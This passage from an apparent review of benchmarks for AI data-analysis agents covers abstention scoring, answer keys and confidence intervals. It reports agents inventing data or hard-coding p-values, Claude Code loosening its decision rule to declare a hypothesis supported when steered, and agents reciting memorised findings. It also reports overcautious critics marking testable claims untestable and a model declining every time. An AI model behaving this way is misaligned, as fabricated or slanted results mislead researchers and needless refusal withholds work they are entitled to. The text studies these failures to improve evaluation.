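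A bigger problem is that the benchmark's error rates count only false claims that the agent calls true and true claims that it calls false, so calling an answerable claim non-verifiable doesn't count as an error. An agent that called every claim non-verifiable would have error rates of zero and would recognise all 100 non-verifiable claims. The agent whose code failed most often had the lowest false-positive rate on genomics claims, at 5.4%, and its many non-answers may be part of the reason.

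Newer agents still answer questions after the evidence has been removed. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and altered the data so that it no longer supported any answer, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In one run, the agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing and then chose it anyway, as "the only option left". PECAM1 is the correct answer in the benchmark's original key. Across the questions, agents running on Claude models kept 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was removed.

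Zhang and Li score an agent's response to missing evidence in two ways. An agent passes the lenient score if it either changes its answer or explicitly states that the data don't support one, but only the explicit statement passes the strict score. The strict score better measures whether an agent withholds an answer when it should, because an agent that switches from one unsupported answer to another would pass the lenient one.

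### Withholding too often

Adding a critic meant to make agents more careful can also stop them from answering questions that the data can settle. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested this with five language models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. One group of agents proposed claims, and others criticised and tried to refute them. The aim was to lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

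Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "uncertain", so they missed many true claims. In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate couldn't be calculated. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and its false discovery rate was 0.75. When a model accepts nearly everything, that rate is roughly the share of false claims in the test set, so it is a weak measure of the model's judgement. The same criticism procedure thus had opposite effects on different models, and an evaluator can't assume that a critic that suits one model will suit another.

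Stoffl and colleagues also varied the role of the critic, using the open models.

| Critic's role | Evidence label correct | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 60.8% | 73.2% |
| Checks the code (the usual setting) | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| Takes part in every phase | 53.2% | 66.5% |

A critic that only checked code made little difference. When it also took part in planning, it raised unfounded doubts about whether the data were adequate. The lead investigator then marked testable claims as untestable or switched to a substitute measurement. The longer discussions also gave the coding agent more text to process, and its code got worse. Stoffl and colleagues found these problems by reading the runs and don't report how often each occurred.

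Label accuracy fell from 91.0% to 81.4% even on the easy heart claims. The fall in verdict accuracy probably understates how much performance dropped, because a run that stops during planning never reaches a verdict. A testable claim wrongly marked as untestable therefore lowers the label score but is left out of the verdict score.

Critics can be useful for narrower jobs. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi et al., 2026) found that adding a critic improved badly formed responses from agents running on open models by up to 22%. A badly formed response is easier to recognise than an inadequate dataset, which may be why the results differ.

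### Scoring so that neither habit pays

An agent may withhold answers to many unanswerable questions because it abstains often, not because it can tell which questions are unanswerable. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight language models 194 questions about Arctic science, once with the correct answer available and once without it. With the answer available, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. How often a model abstained therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the correct answer was available. No expert checked the questions, so some may be faulty.

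Scoring by ordinary accuracy does little to discourage guessing either. In the VERITAS bank, 54 of the 64 claims have a yes or no answer. An agent that got all of those right but also answered yes or no on the other 10, where it should have withheld an answer, would still score 84%.

Scoring answerable and unanswerable versions of a task together solves both problems. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks for general-purpose agents. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. The table applies this scoring to four imaginary data-analysis agents that are always right when they answer a claim the data can settle.

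| Agent | Correct when the data suffice | Withholds when they don't | Average | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always withholds | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Withholds at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Withholds only when the data fall short | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that withholds at random with probability q gets both halves of a pair right with probability q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%. Most of these tasks were not data analyses, so the figures don't predict how the models would do on the VERITAS bank.

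An evaluator can make similar pairs from existing positive controls. For the claim that taller people have larger left ventricles, deleting the height column creates an untestable version. Keeping only 20 of the 150 people usually creates an underpowered version, because it lowers the power to detect a correlation of 0.3 from 0.96 to about 0.25. The effect is real, so some samples of 20 will still give a significant result, and the evaluator has to run the reference analysis on each sample before labelling it.

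The alteration must also leave no other trace. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent detected an alteration from a file name stored inside a compressed file. They now process altered and unaltered files the same way.

The agent's reason for abstaining needs grading too. *AgentAbstain* doesn't count silently stopping as abstention, so a crash can't pass as good judgement. VERITAS could apply a similar standard with little extra work, because its plans already include a list of missing requirements. A run on the blood-pressure claim would then be correct only if that list included blood pressure. For an underpowered control, the agent would have to name the small group and the effect the sample could have missed.

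Where pairs are impractical, an evaluator can penalise wrong answers more heavily than withheld ones. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a withheld answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. An agent that is right with probability p then expects

p − k × (1 − p)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of three points, answering pays only if the agent is more than 75% likely to be right. The evaluator has to tell the agent the penalty in advance, and the agent has to estimate its own accuracy reasonably well. On claims that the data can't settle, withholding should earn the point and any yes or no should incur the penalty.

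The right penalty depends on how much harm a false finding does, and evaluators may disagree about that. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) compares the share of scientific claims a model answers with its error rate on those answers, which avoids having to choose a penalty. When a model withholds more answers, its error rate on the rest should fall. If the rate stays the same, the model is giving up answers without avoiding mistakes.

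## Whether a correct label rests on a valid analysis

Most of the positive controls in the VERITAS bank are textbook facts, so an agent can get them right without analysing any data. An agent that answered from medical knowledge alone would say yes to all 37 positive controls and no to all 16 reversed-direction and no-effect controls. According to the answer key, 33 of the yes answers and all 16 no answers would be right. Even if the agent got all six underpowered controls wrong, it would be right on 49 of the 59 testable claims, or 83%. The GPT-5.2 version of VERITAS got 81.0% of its verdicts right.

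A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence of a correct analysis. The evidence label is harder to get right from memory, because the evaluator derives it from statistics that the agent's script has to produce.

### Five simpler ways to test the same claims

Stoffl and colleagues compared VERITAS with five baselines, each of which uses a single language model:

- **Direct reasoning.** The model gets summary statistics for each group and answers without writing code.
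- **Code on prepared features.** The model gets a table of every patient's measurements and writes one script to analyse it.
- **One-shot code.** The model gets only the claim and the instructions for the data interface, and writes one script for the whole analysis.
- **Iterative code.** The model can also read its script's output and revise the script, in up to three rounds.
- **Staged pipeline.** The model follows VERITAS's own instructions for planning, coding and interpretation, without any other agents.

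The table gives accuracy on the testable claims, with the evidence label before the verdict.

| Method | Open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | no label, 56.1% | no label, 55.9% |
| Code on prepared features | 58.1%, 63.8% | 63.7%, 70.7% |
| One-shot code | 39.0%, 63.2% | 52.9%, 72.8% |
| Iterative code | 46.3%, 66.0% | 64.7%, 76.6% |
| Staged pipeline | 55.1%, 58.0% | 60.8%, 65.5% |
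| VERITAS | 63.4%, 71.4% | 70.0%, 81.0% |

Direct reasoning did slightly worse than always answering yes, which would score 58%. With GPT-5.2, it got 85.2% of the heart claims right but only 27.7% of the tumour claims. The imaginary textbook agent would get at least 80% of the tumour claims right, so GPT-5.2 was not simply relying on medical knowledge. It probably gave no definite answer on many tumour claims, because group summaries can't settle a question about survival.

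The hardest tier (L5) has five claims that need a statistical model with several variables. The single-model baselines reached up to 92% verdict accuracy there, but none of their runs got the right evidence label. All five claims are positive controls, marked "supported" in the answer key, so always answering "supported" would score 100%. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the baselines guessed correctly without valid statistics.

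VERITAS got the right label in 30% of its L5 runs with the open models and 16% with GPT-5.2. Both rates are above zero, but with GPT-5.2 its most common verdict was yes on each of the five claims, while its most common label was "invalid" on four of them. The criticism of the baselines also applies to most of its runs.

A score of exactly zero for every baseline is also a little suspicious. GPT-5.2 can surely fit a survival model at least once in 50 runs, so the scores may partly reflect how the evaluator reads the results. In one failure on the claim about IDH mutations and enhancing tissue, a format check rejected a statistically valid analysis, so an "invalid" label doesn't prove the analysis was bad.

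Across all the tumour claims, the GPT-5.2 version got 83.2% of its verdicts right but only 50.7% of its labels. On the heart claims, it got 78.9% of its verdicts and 90.0% of its labels right. Stoffl and colleagues take the small overall gap of 11 points as a sign that the verdicts rest largely on computed statistics. But that figure averages a 32.5-point gap on the tumour claims with an 11.1-point gap in the opposite direction on the heart claims, and many correct verdicts on the tumour claims came without a correct label.

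An evaluator can require both the verdict and the label to be right. The next table applies this requirement to the most common verdict and the most common label for each of the 59 testable claims, although the two may come from different runs.

| | Open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37 | 41 |
| Only the verdict right | 6 | 8 |
| Only the label right | 3 | 4 |
| Neither right | 13 | 6 |

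All the claims where only the verdict was right are about tumours. When Stoffl and colleagues replaced all the models in the open version with smaller ones of 8 billion parameters, label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 19.0%, but verdict accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 65.9%. On the tumour claims, the smaller models got 64.7% of the verdicts right but only 4.7% of the labels.

The comparison between the staged pipeline and VERITAS is meant to isolate the value of teamwork. VERITAS leads on labels by 8.3 points with the open models and 9.2 with GPT-5.2. With the open models, however, the two systems also differ in which model writes the code. The pipeline uses one 20-billion-parameter model for everything, while VERITAS uses a 30-billion-parameter model that specialises in code for the coding.

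### Runs that end without a verdict

The verdict accuracies above leave out runs that gave no verdict. The open-model version of VERITAS gave a verdict in 486 of its 590 runs on testable claims, and about 347 of those verdicts were correct. Counting the missing verdicts as wrong lowers its accuracy from 71.4% to 58.8%. The GPT-5.2 version gave 552 verdicts, and the same adjustment lowers its accuracy from 81.0% to 75.6%.

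This changes the ranking. Four of the five baselines gave a verdict in essentially every run, so their scores stay the same. Judging from its published percentages, the fifth, iterative code, gave no verdict in about 70 runs with the open model and 45 with GPT-5.2, which would lower its accuracy to about 58% and 71%. The open-model version of VERITAS then falls behind two simpler baselines, code on prepared features (63.8%) and one-shot code (63.2%). The GPT-5.2 version stays first, about three points ahead of one-shot code.

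Which figure matters depends on the user. A researcher who already has a verdict needs to know how often verdicts are right and can ignore runs that end without one, since they don't mislead anyone, but a researcher choosing between systems should count those runs as failures.

Even for the first purpose, the average over completed runs overstates performance, because runs on hard claims more often end without a verdict. The open models gave a verdict in nearly all heart runs but only about two thirds of tumour runs, so the easier heart claims count for more in the average. If every claim had the same number of verdicts, the open models' average would be about 68% instead of 71.4%.

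Leaving out failed runs can also make a drop in accuracy look like a rise. In one experiment, Stoffl and colleagues gave the open-model version the experts' outlines instead of the image model's. Verdict accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.7% on hearts and from 49.0% to 47.3% on tumours, yet the combined figure rose from 71.4% to 77.2%. Most of the tumour runs must have ended without a verdict, so the combined figure mainly reflected the heart runs. Across all runs, including those without a verdict, accuracy fell from 58.8% to at most 49%.

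### What the diagnostic rates count

Stoffl and colleagues also report rates for particular kinds of failure. The rates have different denominators, and the paper doesn't state all of them.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Yes verdicts whose evidence label isn't "supported" | Yes verdicts |
| False refutation | "Refuted" labels that disagree with the key | "Refuted" labels |
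| Hallucinated significance | Yes verdicts with a p-value of 0.05 or more, or none | Not stated |
| Synthetic data | Scripts that make up data instead of using the measurements | Not stated |
| Hard-coded threshold | Scripts with the 0.05 threshold written into the code | Not stated |
| Verifiable output | Runs that report the test, sample sizes, effect size and p-value | All runs |

The results are percentages, with the open models before GPT-5.2.

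| Method | Over-claiming | False refutation | Hallucinated significance | Synthetic data | Hard-coded threshold | Verifiable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared features | 44.7, 34.7 | 7.4, 15.3 | 10.9, 11.7 | 0.2, 2.2 | 0.7, 4.1 | 81.9, 82.8 |
| One-shot code | 65.1, 45.4 | 6.7, 8.6 | 8.7, 11.0 | 0.2, 1.6 | 1.4, 2.7 | 82.3, 81.2 |
| Iterative code | 25.6, 14.8 | 10.2, 11.7 | 1.5, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 12.2, 3.3 | 53.6, 70.5 |
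| Staged pipeline | 3.8, 13.0 | 8.5, 7.9 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.5 | 17.2, 10.9 | 57.7, 68.1 |
| VERITAS | 7.2, 20.0 | 24.2, 12.6 | 2.7, 0.4 | 10.9, 3.6 | 2.4, 15.0 | 77.3, 86.6 |

The open-model version of VERITAS combines a low overclaiming rate (7.2%) with the highest false-refutation rate (24.2%). Both figures can come from the same weak code. If a script mixes up the patients so thoroughly that it never finds a significant effect, the agents never answer yes, so they never overclaim. But they label every claim with a large enough sample "refuted". In this bank that would be 53 claims, 33 of which the key lists as supported, for a false-refutation rate of 62%.

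The open models' most common label was "refuted" on four tumour claims that the key lists as supported, two about survival and two about dead tissue. Those four could account for nearly all the false refutations. The key contradicts itself on one of them, about the share of dead tissue in grade 4 tumours, so the true rate of false refutations may be somewhat lower.

A correct answer can also count as an overclaim. On five tumour claims, four of them in the hardest tier, the GPT-5.2 version usually gave the correct answer, yes, but its most common label was "invalid". Each run that gave the correct answer without usable statistics counts as an overclaim, and these runs probably make up a large part of the version's 20.0% overclaiming rate. The staged pipeline's rate of 3.8% is lower than the 7.2% that Stoffl and colleagues call the lowest.

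Inventing data is the most direct way to reach a correct label without an analysis. A script that invents ejection fractions of about 20% for patients and 60% for healthy people would support the textbook claim every time. VERITAS checks for made-up data and fails the run if it detects any. The open-model version has a synthetic-data rate of 10.9%, compared with less than 1% for every open-model baseline. Stoffl and colleagues attribute the difference partly to VERITAS attempting harder analyses, but the switch to another coding model is at least as plausible an explanation.

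The 15.0% rate for hard-coded thresholds is the least informative because the paper describes the problem in two ways. The appendix defines it as writing the 0.05 threshold into the script, which is harmless and might happen in any ordinary script. The main text describes it as writing in the p-value itself instead of calculating it, which would be fraud in a human analyst. Readers can't tell whether the rate is a problem without knowing which of these the search found.

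The four items make it possible to check an analysis, but an output counts as verifiable just for containing them, whether or not anyone has checked it. One-shot code with the open model provided the items in 82.3% of runs, but only 39.0% of its labels were correct.

### Grading the p-value as well as the decision

An unsuitable test can produce a correct label, because the label depends only on whether the p-value is below 0.05 and on one further check. That check is the direction of the effect if the result is significant, and the power if it is not. A stricter answer key would also include the p-value.

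In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) built such a key for P-Bench, a benchmark of 425 tasks. They took statistical claims from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching material, and reran the original analyses to get a p-value and a decision for each. Experts then checked every task. The agent receives the research question, the data and a description of the variables. It has to choose a method, run it in R, and report a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

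The researchers classify 222 of the tasks as hard, either because the method needs careful specification or because they damaged the data on purpose. Traps in these tasks include outliers, unequal variances and clustered observations, such as several measurements from one person. A test that treats clustered observations as independent usually gives a p-value that is too small.

One task is to determine whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of a tissue sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme tumours make a linear regression highly significant, while a rank test finds no significant association. GPT-5.4 identified the outliers, fitted the linear regression anyway and reported an association. Its code ran without errors, and someone who looked only at the p-value would have missed the problem.

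Miao and colleagues score each answer in two ways. The Raw score requires the right decision. The Strict score also requires a p-value close to the one in the key, after converting both to positions on the normal curve:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

The two z values must differ by less than 0.5. If the key has a p-value of 0.018, z is about 2.4, and the Strict score accepts any p-value between about 0.004 and 0.05.

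| Agent | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 made the correct decision on 58.3% of the hard tasks, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Only about half of those correct decisions came with a p-value close to the one in the answer key.

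The other half may still have been sound. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can be defensible for one question, but the key contains the result of only one. The Strict score can also reject a valid analysis when the effect is very strong. For the claim about ejection fraction and dilated cardiomyopathy, a t-test gives a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ and a Mann–Whitney test about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Both tests show a clear effect, but their z values are roughly 11.1 and 6.6, so an agent that didn't choose the test used in the key would fail. The Strict score is best read as a lower limit on how many analyses were valid, and the Raw score as an upper limit.

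### Training an agent on tasks with known answers

Fisher-R1, the last agent in the table, is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that Miao and colleagues trained to test hypotheses. Each of the 8,642 simulated training tasks combines one of 27 statistical methods with an invented study, a sample size and an effect that is null, borderline or medium. The researchers tuned the borderline effects by simulation so that the p-values fall in an ambiguous range, where the choice of method is most likely to change the decision.

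In one task, 200 web requests go to two groups of servers, and the agent must test whether the response times differ. Response times are very uneven, with a few extremely slow requests. The intended Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.018, while a t-test gives 0.071, which leads to the wrong decision.

The answer key records what the intended method finds in the simulated data. This result may differ from the effect built into the simulation. On about 5% of the null tasks, a sound test will be significant by chance, and the key's answer will be "reject". This is appropriate because the agent should learn to analyse the data it has, and it can't know how they were generated.

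Training had two stages. Qwen first learned to imitate 3,851 successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then practised on the simulated tasks and received a reward for each attempt:

reward = 0.9 × exp(−|difference in z|) + 0.1 × (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0)

Capping the z values at 5 here removes the problem with very strong effects. An attempt in the wrong format gets a reward of 0. In the server task, the t-test is off by about 0.55 in z and leads to the wrong decision, so its reward is about 0.52. The reward therefore depends mostly on the p-value, and an agent gains little by guessing the decision.

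The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version did best with both stages. Imitation alone raised its Strict score on hard tasks only from 13.2% to 14.3%, practice alone raised it to 25.2%, and the two together raised it to 30.6%. The larger version slightly outperforms GPT-5.4 on the hard tasks, though GPT-5.4 makes more correct decisions on the easy ones.

Most of the remaining errors are of judgement. In one run of the smaller version over all 425 tasks, 213 answers failed the Strict score. Of these, 78 had a badly specified model or study design, including 29 with the wrong method, and 65 mishandled faulty data. Another 36 were technical failures. The researchers found no case in which the agent made all the right choices and still got the wrong p-value.

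Faulty data remained the biggest weakness. The Strict score was 23.1% on damaged datasets and 57.2% on clean ones, probably in part because only 60 of the training tasks contained missing values or outliers.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

GPT-5.4 detected the outliers in the tumour data and continued the analysis despite them. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in biology, using eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its benchmark has 203 tasks at three levels: 79 on whether data are fit for use, 102 on whether an analysis is sound and 22 on proposing hypotheses.

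The analysis tasks are based on real public datasets. The researchers introduced a confound in 36 tasks, a tool trap in 34 and a statistical pitfall in 8. A tool trap is a setting or procedure that runs normally but gives a misleading result. One task is to find the stretches of DNA that carry a chemical mark called H3K27me3. The software looks for narrow peaks by default, but this mark covers broad regions. The default setting therefore produces a list that looks complete but breaks the regions into fragments and underestimates their total length.

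Huang and colleagues grade each analysis on whether the results are correct, whether the agent recognised the problem, whether it chose a suitable method, and whether its conclusion reflects the remaining limits, then average the four scores. Only 34.2% of the analyses earned a perfect score.

The agents fully recognised the problem in 425 analyses of altered data. In 126 of these (29.6%), they got only half credit for the conclusion. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of such cases, at 19.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the highest, at 37.8%. An agent can therefore mention a limitation in its report without taking it into account in its result.

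The data-quality tasks include eight clean datasets, which work like no-effect controls by testing whether an agent reports faults in sound data. Across the eight models, the agents correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 cases. Opus accepted five of its eight clean datasets and Astra only one. Astra still had the highest average score on data quality, because 64 of the 79 tasks at this level contain a fault. An agent that reports a fault in every dataset therefore loses little, just as an agent that always answers yes does well when most of the controls are positive.

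*DISCERN* also directly tests whether agents rely on textbook knowledge. It asks the agent what it expects before showing the evidence, and counts the case only if the evidence contradicts that answer. Some contradictions occur naturally in the data. *DISCERN* creates others by reversing a well-known relationship, such as the direction of a gene's effect on a trait, and generating matching statistics. Kimi K3 followed the evidence and proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of these cases, while Astra declined every time. Declining is different from repeating the textbook answer, and the grading gives partial credit for a justified refusal. But because Astra always declined, its results don't show whether it can tell strong evidence from weak.

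### The same estimates with a different conclusion

A sound analysis can also end in an unsupported verdict. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to pick the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, and Claude Code often reached a verdict that its sound analysis didn't support. The hypothesis predicts negative effects, and the table compares runs under this instruction with runs under neutral instructions.

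| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that are significantly negative | 18.7% → 26.0% | 23.4% → 24.7% |
| Runs that conclude in support | 2 → 18 of 20 | 3 → 5 of 20 |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 → 8 of 20 | 0 → 3 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's estimates as essentially unchanged, because the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. With 20 runs per condition, overlapping intervals can't show that the estimates stayed the same. The share of significantly negative estimates rose by about two fifths, and the methods changed a good deal. For example, the share of models that controlled for the type of welfare state fell from 65.3% to 24.6%. Still, 90% of the conclusions supported the hypothesis, even though about three quarters of the estimates did not.

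This is possible because each run produces many estimates. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code fitted 53 models per run on average and Codex 18. The agent has to combine the estimates into one verdict, and the data don't determine how. A typical rule in Claude Code's plans under these instructions was to declare support if at least four of six survey questions showed a significant negative effect. Human researchers face the same problem. When 73 research teams analysed the same data earlier, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

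The rule was often missing, and Claude Code's final reports cited one from the plan in only 2 of the 20 runs with the instruction, compared with 10 of the 20 neutral runs. In three runs with the instruction, Claude Code loosened the standard instead. In one of these, it declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of 18 main effects were in the right direction, whether or not they were significant.

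Codex wrote more rules under the instruction, but more of them were easy to satisfy. In five runs, up from one, the rule would count the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration had a significant negative effect, which makes it more likely that the rule would be met by chance.

Someone who read only Claude Code's conclusions would wrongly infer that its analyses had reversed. The VERITAS rule avoids this problem for a single test because the evaluator sets the rule in advance and the agents can't change it. For an analysis with dozens of estimates, the evaluator would have to specify beforehand which estimates count and how many must agree.

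## What a score on controls can and cannot establish

A score on controls is an estimate from a sample of claims. Even if the answer key has no mistakes and every correct verdict rests on a valid analysis, the number of claims limits the score's precision, and an agent may do better or worse on other kinds of claims.

### Small numbers of claims

Suppose an agent gets nine of 12 reversed-direction controls right. Its score is 75%, but the 95% interval for its accuracy on such claims runs from about 47% to 91%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which suits small samples:

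(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of claims and z is 1.96.

The VERITAS bank has 12 claims in its reversed-direction group, including the misfiled one about age and tumour volume. Going by the most common verdict, the GPT-5.2 version got eight right and the open-model version got 11, giving 95% confidence intervals for accuracy of 39% to 86% and 65% to 99%. Both versions tested the same claims, so the three that only one version got right are more informative. The open-model version was right on all three, but if the two versions were equally good, one or the other would be right on all three a quarter of the time.

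A perfect score on a few no-effect controls is even less informative. If an agent's false-positive rate is f, it has a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ of making no errors on n independent claims. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at the 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| No-effect claims, all answered correctly | Highest compatible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
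| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The GPT-5.2 version's most common verdict was right on all four no-effect claims in the bank, but with only four claims, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 53%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 independent no-effect claims with no errors, or 93 with one error.

Requiring no false positives in 59 null datasets is too strict for an agent that properly uses the usual significance level of 0.05. A sound test at that level gives about three false positives in 59 null datasets and has only a 5% chance of giving none. A more realistic aim is to show that the false positive rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator needs about 180 null datasets for an 80% chance of showing this. An evaluator can easily make that many by shuffling a dataset, but would struggle to write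 180 good nonsense claims about hearts.

### Ten runs of one claim are not ten claims

Stoffl and colleagues ran every claim ten times, so the 12 claims in the reversed-direction group produced 120 runs. The GPT-5.2 version assigned the right evidence label in 77.5% of them. If these were 120 independent tests, the 95% interval would run from 69% to 84%.

All ten runs of a claim use the same wording, patients and reference answer, so an agent that gets the claim wrong once will often get it wrong again. Among the no-effect controls, the open models' label was right in all 20 runs on the two claims about scan settings, but in only seven of 20 on the two claims about men and women with glioblastoma. Their score on these controls therefore depends heavily on which four claims the researchers happened to write.

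Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem:

effective number of claims = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per claim, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same claim. The 120 runs count as 120 claims if ρ is 0 and as 12 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 22, and the interval widens to 57–90%.

A large number of runs can be misleading, because a hundred runs on one claim measure an agent's consistency on that claim well but provide almost no information about how it will do on the next. The researchers ran two claims 100 times each. The open models gave 164 verdicts on them, of which 121 (74%) were right. Treating the verdicts as independent gives an interval of 67% to 80%. But the agents were right every time on the ejection-fraction claim and 38% of the time on the claim about MGMT and survival, so their accuracy on each claim was outside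 the interval.

An evaluator can handle this by calculating the share of correct runs for each claim and then resampling whole claims, instead of single runs, to get an interval. For this bank, even that interval is somewhat too narrow. Eleven of the 29 testable heart claims compare the same 30 patients who have dilated cardiomyopathy with the same 30 healthy people, so one mistake in selecting those groups could affect all 11.

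### How the mix of claims changes the score

Direct reasoning, the baseline without any code, got 56% of its verdicts right. Always answering yes would score 54% or 58%, depending on which of the two published counts of supported claims is correct. The similar scores might suggest that direct reasoning amounted to always answering yes.

The scores for each dataset show that the verdicts from direct reasoning were not all yes, although their average score is close to what always answering yes would produce. With the open model, direct reasoning got 83% of the heart verdicts right but only 30% of the tumour verdicts, and the split was similar with GPT-5.2. Always answering yes would score 55% on the hearts and between 53% and 60% on the tumours.

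The mix of controls can also change which system comes first, even if the systems stay the same. If missing verdicts count as wrong, the GPT-5.2 version of VERITAS got 79% of the positive controls and 55% of the reversed-direction controls right, while the open models got 58% and 71%. In a bank with equal numbers of the two kinds, GPT-5.2 would lead by 67% to 65%. With three reversed-direction controls for every positive control, the open models would lead by 68% to 61%.

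Balanced accuracy reduces this dependence on the mix. The evaluator calculates accuracy separately for claims whose right answer is yes, no and inconclusive, then averages the three figures. The table shows balanced accuracy for the most common verdicts in the published list and for the imaginary textbook agent, which answers from medical knowledge and gets every underpowered control wrong.

| Agent | Yes (34 claims) | No (20) | Inconclusive (5) | Ordinary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
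|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Textbook agent | 97% | 80% | 0% | 83% | 59% |
| VERITAS, open models | 71% | 75% | 80% | 73% | 75% |
| VERITAS, GPT-5.2 | 85% | 75% | 100% | 83% | 87% |

Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish the GPT-5.2 version from an agent that never opens the data, but balanced accuracy separates them by 28 points. The drawback is that balanced accuracy gives more weight to each claim in a small group. Each of the five inconclusive claims counts for almost seven points, compared with one point for each yes claim, and most of the 28-point gap comes from those five.

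Evaluators should report accuracy for each kind of control, along with the number of claims and the number of runs that gave no verdict. If they need a single figure, they should use balanced accuracy. Neither measure is enough to predict how often an agent will be right in practice when it says a claim is true, because that also depends on what proportion of the claims people ask about are true.

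### When competent analysts disagree

The intervals above assume that each claim has one right answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how far agents agree when they all analyse the same data. The agents ran on four language models and had three questions to answer:

- Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
- Does AI assistance make programming tasks take longer?
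- Do people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely?

For each question, the researchers specified the quantity to estimate, so that agents wouldn't disagree merely because they had measured different things. They varied the instructions, from a sceptical version to one that told agents to get the most favourable result by any means. Another agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and rejected analyses with serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

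The analyses of the television question that passed still disagreed about the direction of the effect. They differed in the number of background variables, the type of regression, and how they calculated standard errors and combined survey years. Human analysts disagree too. In an earlier study of the football data, 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Some of the disagreement among the agents came from their instructions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most demanding instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. An analysis could also pass the audit and still be wrong. In a few runs (under 1%), the agent confused the direction of its own result, and the auditor did not reliably notice. Bertran and colleagues had to correct these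 errors with a fixed check of the sign, and they acknowledge that it is still an open question how to evaluate such auditors. The study is good evidence that plausible analyses can disagree, but weaker evidence about how often sound analyses disagree.

This means that an agent tested on a bank of controls can lose marks for a defensible analysis. One solution is to run several reasonable analyses of each claim in advance and keep the claim only if they all lead to the same label. The ejection-fraction claim would pass easily, but the claim about MGMT and survival might not, since its p-value was 0.023 in one good run. However, most of the remaining claims would have large effects, so the bank would become easier.

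The alternative is to specify the method in the claim. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams in the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's. A single reference answer is then fair, but the control no longer tests whether the agent can choose a method. It would make sense to test execution with fixed methods and judgement with a range of acceptable answers, and to score the two separately.

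### From known claims to new ones

A researcher who uses an agent wants to know how well it will do on claims that nobody has settled, and its score on controls may not predict this. Even within the VERITAS bank, the GPT-5.2 version got nine out of ten heart labels right but only about half of the tumour labels.

Controls are often easier than real questions. Evaluators choose positive controls because the field agrees on them, and the field usually agrees because the effect is large or many studies have found it. Open questions are more likely to involve small effects, messy measurements or disputed methods.

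The answer may also be in the model's training data. In pilot runs of the football question, some agents reported the published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues chose their other two questions partly because the answers were less likely to be in training data. For the programming question, they also reversed the direction of the original hypothesis.

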